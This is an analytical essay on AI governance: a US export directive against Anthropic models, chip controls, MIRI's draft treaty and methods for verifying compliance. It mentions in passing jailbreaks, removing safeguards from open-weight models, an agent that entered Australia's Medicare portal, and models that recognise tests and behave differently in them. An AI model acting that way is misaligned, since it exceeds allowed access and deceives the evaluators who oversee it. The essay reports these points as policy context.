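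Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, though it had admitted at launch that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry. A government could reply that a jailbreak matters more in a more capable model, even if the first demonstration is harmless.

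The order was poorly suited to the danger in either case. An American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal can, but export law covers only exports and foreign persons. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left Fable 5 available to every American user, with the same flaw. The order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not restrict foreign users alone.

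Anthropic said it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear, transparent process set out in law. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 American organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. The same day, another American developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

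Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The company began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government had thus used a licence requirement to obtain commitments that the executive order had left voluntary.

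### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two powers. One allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously supports a ban on civilians from allied countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the second power to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

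The larger difficulty is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, since the weights stay on the company's servers. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But according to the Harvard Law Review, BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original source code from it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that its authority did not cover remote use of software as a service.

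The best reply is that rivals can use remote access for distillation, which may in practice transfer some of the technology. That would justify limiting bulk use by rival laboratories, but hardly banning ordinary customers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helps someone develop a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify. But the letter targeted the models and named no such items.

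On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. The government lifted it a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. BIS can therefore still send a similar letter to another company, which would have to comply before contesting it.

### What the order meant for allies

The directive made no exception for allies. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but under the letter's terms its staff lost access too. In June, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to its strongest cyber models, had expanded to another 150 organisations in 15 countries. But when access was partly restored on 26 June, the first to regain Mythos 5 were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

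Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe must have its own operational controls and depend less on American models, because Washington may change the terms of access for its own reasons. Their case would be just as strong if the security concern had been entirely justified. A German power company that uses Fable 5 to find flaws in its systems needs to know whether it will still have the model next week. The directive gave it no notice and no one in Germany to appeal to. The directive therefore probably did more to encourage other countries to build their own AI than to keep a dangerous capability from an adversary, who lost access for less than three weeks.

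### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on controls. The main forum for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which 42 states maintain common lists of weapons and sensitive technology. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law and decides on its own licences. Members add items by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes. China and Israel are not members.

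In December 2013 the members added a control related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control of a program. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. The control covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

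Security researchers objected to the part on technology. A researcher in Canada who found a flaw in an American product would often need to send the maker a detailed explanation of how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. BIS proposed applying the control in American law in 2015, but withdrew the proposal after companies and researchers sent hundreds of mostly critical comments. The United States then sought changes at Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of information for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. BIS issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

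An AI control would face a harder version of this problem. Negotiators could exempt a researcher's report because they could describe its purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by far less than eight years. Wassenaar's lists generally exclude software already in the public domain, so a new entry for AI models would not cover published weights unless members changed that principle.

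### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. According to Kurosaki, its declaration had 24 signatories by July 2026, including Australia, Britain and Japan. The declaration isn't binding and sets no common list of items that need a licence.

Leaving out Russia and China makes agreement easier, and a group that includes important chip-making countries could in principle coordinate effective controls. So far, membership has not protected signatories from American controls, evidently because the United States still trusts its own licensing more than its partners' promises. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed, yet the November rule requires licences for chips going to both. Israel has also signed, but Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status that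 would make it easier for foundries to ship their chips.

### Smuggling and Chinese computing capacity

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm only part of this smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

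The middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be a serious leak. If they were all H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 2.2 billion, almost as much as that of the H20s sold legally. Analysts think Nvidia legally sold about a million H20s in China in 2024, each with a TPP of about 2,370, for a total of roughly 2.4 billion. At the low end of the range, the smuggled chips would add only 160 million.

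Even so, China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI found in 2025 that American systems accounted for about 75 per cent of the performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and Chinese systems 15 per cent, though the database covers only a fraction of the world's machines. The controls probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because American companies also have more money to spend. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

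The results for Chinese models are less encouraging for supporters of the controls. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first American limits. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and still published the leading open-weight model of June 2026. AISI's estimate of the delay on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and July 2026, while the controls remained in place. The delay might have shortened faster without them, but no one can observe that.

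### The case for and against chip controls

Chips suit export controls better than almost anything else in AI. They are physical objects that an inspector can count, few companies can make the best ones, and a buyer needs new ones every few years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. A country short of chips can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. It can also run fewer AI agents at once, which matters if an intelligence service wants thousands of them to attack networks. Delaying such a country by even a few months may give hospitals and software companies time to repair security flaws.

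Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips and deprive American ones of revenue they could spend on research. They also point out that engineers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. The argument about domestic chips has some merit in the long run, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022 and would probably have pursued it without the controls. Efficiency is a stronger objection, because chip controls can delay the first Chinese model with a given capability, but the computing needed to match that model falls every year.

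Chip controls also do very little to stop criminals, who can cheaply rent enough computing power to run an open-weight model almost anywhere. The shortage of chips may encourage open publication. A Chinese company that lacks the computing power to serve customers worldwide can gain influence abroad by giving away its model's weights for others to run on their own machines.

### The routes these controls reach

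| Route | American export control in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Licence based on item, destination, user and use | Smuggling, and misuse of licensed chips |
| Rented computing | Licence if a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Smaller rentals from unconnected operators |
| Paid access to a model | No general rule, but BIS can send a letter to one company | Doubt about whether access is an export |
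| Distillation | The same as for paid access | Customers who hide their identity |
| Theft of weights | No specific control | A thief does not apply for a licence |
| Knowledge | Licence to release controlled technology to foreigners | Published research, and most of what engineers know |
| Published weights | None | American rules exclude published software |

The last exclusion has a constitutional basis as well as a practical one. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption programs as weapons for export purposes. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated free speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Officials who wanted to stop an American company from publishing weights could argue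 that nobody reads weights to learn an idea, as people could with Bernstein's code. They might win, since weights that can help someone attack a hospital are more like a tool than a piece of writing.

They would still have to deal with models from other countries. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS claimed authority over some closed weights produced abroad with American chips, and it could try to extend that claim to published weights. But Z.ai is already on the Entity List, and an American licence requirement would not stop it from posting weights online from Beijing.

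## Proposed agreements to restrict dangerous AI

China could order Z.ai to keep a model's weights private, but it has no duty to other countries to do so. An international agreement could create that duty. Proposals for such agreements differ mainly in what they would limit. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, others would restrict who can obtain models or chips, and the most demanding would stop everyone from building more capable systems.

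### Bans on dangerous uses

The most developed agreement on uses of AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the first day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

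The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess risks, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each party can apply the same rules to other companies or address their use of AI in another way. A conference of the parties discusses how the treaty is working but cannot punish anyone.

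For restricting dangerous AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use. A company could therefore train a model that breaks into hardened networks, and an intelligence service could use it abroad, without any breach of the convention.

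In September 2025 a campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. According to CoinGeek, its examples included giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons and the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the campaign did not endorse a particular list, so it left negotiators the hardest task, choosing the red lines.

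Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it also required AI companies to test whether their models can help develop them.

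A ban on certain uses of AI influences governments and companies that fear the consequences of breaking it. It does little to stop a ransomware gang, which is already breaking the law. The red line on releasing cyber agents is more promising because it could prevent the gang from getting the capability.

### Rules on who may obtain models and chips

In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and several colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee air safety and leaves governments to inspect the airlines.

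Each member state would write the organisation's minimum standards into its own law, and the organisation would check whether the state enforced them. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. Countries might have to apply both restrictions to be certified themselves. A few large markets and chip-making countries could start the scheme, and other governments would then have a commercial reason to join.

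In a 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2024), AI scientists described a similar body that would ensure states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. A tripwire is a test result that triggers a precaution agreed in advance, such as a pause in training.

Certification protects trade secrets better than foreign inspection would and lets governments keep more control. However, a certified regulator may be lenient with its own country's companies. The penalties also depend on trade, but a free open-weight model does not pass through customs, and the threat to withhold chips becomes weaker as China makes more of its own.

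An agreement on open weights alone could involve far fewer countries, because only a few host the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Those countries could agree to test models before release and to keep any model above a certain level of cyber ability private for another six months. Added to the delay of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, this would give defenders roughly 10 to 13 months to fix the flaws that such models can find. China would give up the most, since its companies publish many of the leading models, and would probably want something in return, such as easier access to American chips. A single capable company in a country outside the agreement could also undo the delay.

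### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal to limit development itself comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers human extinction from AI a serious risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty with commentary. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so governments should halt progress towards it until somebody does, which could take decades. They give cyberattacks and biological weapons as secondary reasons for the halt.

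Any state could join the agreement, but the United States and China would lead. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and would fund the regular budget. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, subject to a veto by either country. The body's director could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The agreement could hardly take effect without both countries, because inspectors from each would have to approve the larger training runs.

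Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a party to an agreement. The MIRI researchers point out that Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses:

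- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10²³ operations, nobody may give further training to an existing model.
- Above 10²² operations but within those limits, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² operations, developers need no approval.

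The highest limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the Biden administration's control on model weights. It is also about a third of the computing DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, so the draft would rule out new models on the scale of some that are two years old. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but they say no one can predict those abilities before training the model.

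Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have to find and register these groups within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them under constant monitoring, but the chips would have to be switched off if the monitors could not rule out prohibited training. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap annual production.

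Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Those times hold only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a result that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²², and 16 H100s could produce it in less than a month.

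The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, though research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

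The MIRI researchers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. But that law mostly concerned a small field under government control, whereas universities and companies worldwide already teach machine learning and publish research on it. A better method for training a medical model may also work for a general one. The draft needs the research ban to keep its computing limits meaningful, but the ban would be the hardest part to define fairly.

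### States that stay out

MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China deal without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and the draft would put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

Member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to a state outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell it many other modern chips, including the kinds used in phones and cars. That state could still rent monitored chips in a member country, although members could ban such rentals too.

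If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. All members would promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures of this kind.

Refusing to sell chips is generally lawful unless a trade agreement requires the sale. Sabotaging or bombing a data centre owned by a state outside the treaty would require the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, and training a model is not an armed attack as governments usually understand the term. The parties' promise not to obstruct one another would not take away the outside state's rights. The draft's most forceful remedy would therefore lack a clear legal basis against states that have not joined, where it is most likely to be needed.

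Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Some people in the industry favour preparing for a halt without starting one. In July 2026, staff from several competing companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for government help to build tools that could slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The MIRI researchers object to waiting because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system. Meanwhile, more chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret facilities.

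### Nuclear, chemical and missile precedents

Earlier agreements on dangerous technology relied on different kinds of scarcity and offered different rewards.

| Agreement | What was scarce | Who already had it | What joiners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Five recognised nuclear powers | Access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
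| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Very little, apart from certain ingredients | Mainly the United States and Russia | Equal duties for all and continued trade in listed chemicals |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Engines, guidance systems and experienced engineers | The main military powers and a few others | A voice in the rules, but no guaranteed supplies |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | AI chips and experienced researchers | Mainly the United States and China | Monitored chips and continued use of existing AI |

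The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, partly because it promised them reactors and expertise. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon. Most people would still call that a success compared with a world of dozens of nuclear-armed states. The MIRI researchers do not think a similar record would be good enough for superintelligence, which they say nobody must build even once. But an agreement that only tried to delay dangerous cyber models could tolerate a few failures.

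The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI because the chemicals it covers have many ordinary uses. It defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, so a waterworks may keep chlorine to clean drinking water, but an army may not put it in a shell. Quantity helps inspectors judge the purpose, since a waterworks needs only a limited amount. With AI, a single copy of a model can both repair software and attack it, so an inspector would learn very little about the owner's purpose by counting copies.

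The Missile Technology Control Regime is a possible precedent for supplier states that want to license AI models together. Seven countries founded it, and its 35 members now normally refuse to export rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It is not a treaty, has no inspectors and does not include China. The regime helped persuade Argentina to abandon a missile programme, but North Korea copied Soviet missiles and sold its own versions abroad. Supplier controls of this kind mostly delay the spread of a technology, and a delay of a few months would be more useful to a hospital updating its software than to a government worried about missiles.

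### Copying a model

A company can publish an AI model and still have it, whereas a country that gives away enriched uranium has less left. Nobody can recall the published copies of the model. None of the older agreements had to deal with a weapon that could spread this way, although drawings and expertise could always be copied.

Supporters of chip-based agreements reply that these would control the hardware used to train new models, not copies of existing ones. If nobody trained a more dangerous model, there would be none to copy. Advanced chips resemble uranium much more than model weights do, because their supply is easier to control. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

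The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would work well for future models but less well for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, so they limit only large amounts of further training. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards usually takes far less than 10²² operations, so under the draft a gang could still do this on a few unregistered chips and then use the model to attack a hospital.

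The MIRI researchers also wrote that controls on training would no longer be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running. In August 2025 they did not think existing systems clearly needed controls beyond training. AISI's results on the Zero Energy network make that judgement much less certain for cyberattacks. A version of their agreement written today would probably have to include monitoring of how people use advanced models, which would intrude on privacy far more than checking whether a data centre is training a new one.

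### What governments have done

Governments have so far created forums to discuss AI rather than rules to restrict it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres said they were meant to connect science with policy and give every country a seat at the table, according to Webdunia's *AI को मानवता का भाग्य तय नहीं करने दिया जा सकता*. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports. The panel can inform governments about dangers but has no authority to stop companies from creating them.

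On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that 22 leaders had signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
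- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA has inspectors and decades of agreements that let them into nuclear sites, while the leaders asked countries only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The first request, for mandatory testing, is also oddly addressed to companies, since only a government can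 make testing mandatory for a company's competitors.

The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Netherlands. Britain, China, France and the United States were absent at the launch. The Dutch signature may matter most in practice, since the Netherlands controls ASML's exports. But a group without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build the most capable models.

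Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, considers the appeal a distraction. He argues that a worldwide treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European legislation and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. Such penalties might well have made OpenAI more careful with the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. But governments cannot enforce these laws against every developer, and they can negotiate a treaty while enforcing them.

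Two days after the launch, the Security Council heard from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Besides the ban on biological weapons, Amodei asked for common testing standards, better ways to verify compliance and international reporting of serious incidents. The Council has discussed AI since 2023 and can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

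The United States opposes a global regulator. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reports. This position allows shared tests and the incident channel that Washington agreed with Beijing later that week, but not an agency that could refuse permission to an American company.

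China sounds more favourable. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, though it emphasised helping countries develop AI as much as controlling risks. None of these statements committed China to stopping its companies from publishing powerful models. Beijing also gives up fairly little by supporting a UN institution while Washington blocks one.

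### Concentrated power

MIRI's draft allows remote deactivation of chips, and anyone who could switch off the world's data centres would have enormous power. The draft would also let American and Chinese inspectors read other countries' training code. It would require governments to keep track of researchers, and a government could use those records to find its critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, they think one to ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They also propose a narrow mandate, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near. It is weaker for readers who doubt that, because the agreement would certainly concentrate power, while the concentration it is meant to prevent might never happen.

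Altman told the Security Council that nobody should use the strongest models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". He added that someone who claimed to be the only one who could be trusted with AI could use that claim to justify almost anything, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Delangue again argued for open models. Altman's concern also applies to a council of two governments. Certifying national regulators would avoid much of this problem, because each country would still supervise its own companies.

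### Lost benefits

MIRI's researchers admit that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting the industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. People could keep using today's models, and specialised research in medicine and science would continue. But the draft would stop general-purpose models from improving, and these include many of the most useful recent systems. Software companies would also go without stronger tools for finding flaws before criminals do.

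Supporters answer that a halt would only delay these benefits, while a catastrophe could be permanent. For example, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support. But for a patient who dies during the delay, the loss is permanent too. A complete halt is therefore justified only if catastrophe is likely enough, whereas a six-month delay in publishing certain cyber models is much easier to justify.

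### Unequal treatment

Countries without leading AI companies have reason to suspect that the United States and China would use an agreement to stop others from catching up in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and many other states still resent how slowly those five have disarmed. In 2025, according to Webdunia, Stanford AI researcher Yejin Choi told the Security Council that progress in AI was limited to a few companies and countries.

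MIRI's draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because its limits on training apply equally to the United States and China. But those two countries would keep the strongest existing models, and their inspectors could refuse to approve other countries' projects. Training South Korea's A.X K1 would probably have exceeded the highest limit. If its 1,536 chips were about as fast as H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 73 days, they performed nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

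The MIRI researchers reply that the council can admit more members and that no agreement would work without the two leading powers. This explains why the United States and China need a veto, but not why South Korea should accept it. The September appeal at least recognises the problem by calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits. South Korea might give up training its own large models in return for guaranteed use of models trained elsewhere, much as countries without nuclear weapons received help with reactors. It would want that guarantee written into the treaty because the United States cut off Fable 5 without notice in June.

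## Whether such an agreement could be verified and enforced

Under an agreement like MIRI's, the United States and China would each give up training stronger models, and neither would do so without a way to verify that the other was complying. They would have to check where the chips are, what they are computing, which models exist and what research people are doing. Chips are easier to count than ideas or copies of a file, so most proposals start with chips.

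*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on supervising chips whose location is known. Finding hidden chips gets less attention, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider it the task most likely to fail.

### Chip registers and inspections

The registers in MIRI's draft would list each large group of chips by location, chip type and any serial numbers, and inspectors would compare these entries with the chips they found on site. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras.

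New chips are the easier part to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking them from the factory would work today because so few companies make the essential components. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't address legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. With further research, investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for, presumably including some smuggled into China.

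Under MIRI's draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this lets the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse, but no party has requested a challenge inspection under it. MIRI's draft could instead exclude the suspected state from the vote, but the United States and China would then find it harder to accept.

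### Satellites and power records

A data centre with 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips uses about 10 megawatts. Its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size, and satellites can photograph it without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

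Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres because these use power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating government could prevent.

Deliberate concealment makes verification harder. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an underwater site with 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that satellite images and supply records would probably reveal its construction. Hiding the chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be easier, so they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that their figure for what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence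 agencies may do better.

### Monitoring what chips compute

The owner of a registered chip could use it to run an old model for customers or to train a prohibited one. Inspectors could tell the difference in several ways:

- Security features in the chip could record or limit what it runs.
- Devices on the network cables could measure traffic between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables could also prevent it.
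- Sensors could measure power use and heat.
- The operator could declare each computation, and inspectors could repeat some of them to see whether the results match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six separate layers of evidence, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Engineers still need to design or find suitable network devices and sensors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. When they published their draft in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress.

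Inspectors might also train software to recognise prohibited work. They would briefly examine the code behind some computations, record each one's power use and traffic, and look for similar patterns elsewhere. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear whether this would work between states. An operator could presumably disguise a training run as ordinary use.

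Until such tools are ready, the draft relies on cameras and inspectors inside the data centres. Switching off chips that the inspectors cannot check is technically reliable, but a hospital using the data centre would also lose its AI service.

These methods cannot detect undeclared chips. They are also better at detecting prohibited training than harmful use of an existing model. An AI agent that attacks a power company may have much the same electricity use and network traffic as one that writes software. Inspectors would have to examine what users ask and what the model does to tell them apart.

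### Testing models

Under the draft, the technical body could test any model trained with permission. If a model were more capable than expected, that would suggest someone had broken the research ban or used more chips than declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats such a result only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model.

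Tests also cannot establish the most that a model can do. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, writes that setting such an upper bound is "not currently feasible". Completing a simulated attack shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, additional tools or a larger budget. Some models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy simulation every time, but a skilled criminal might still be able to use it to break into a similar network.

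A treaty can restrict models that have demonstrated a dangerous capability, but it cannot certify other models as safe. Testers also need access to the model, which a government would not provide if it were keeping the model secret.

### Checking research

A few people can do important AI research with little equipment. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban but does not decide which research a treaty should prohibit.

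Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could set up anonymous channels, pay informants, and offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at the sites they visit. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent misconduct, but could discourage the researcher from talking. Scher also lists lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

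Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, and the number of relevant people is manageable, probably thousands or tens of thousands. But these methods would work badly in a country where researchers fear for relatives they would leave behind. They would also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might report it.

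Declared laboratories are easier to supervise than undeclared ones. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors permanently at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in the main AI companies. Software could also screen the companies' code for prohibited methods, provided inspectors could be sure they had received all of it.

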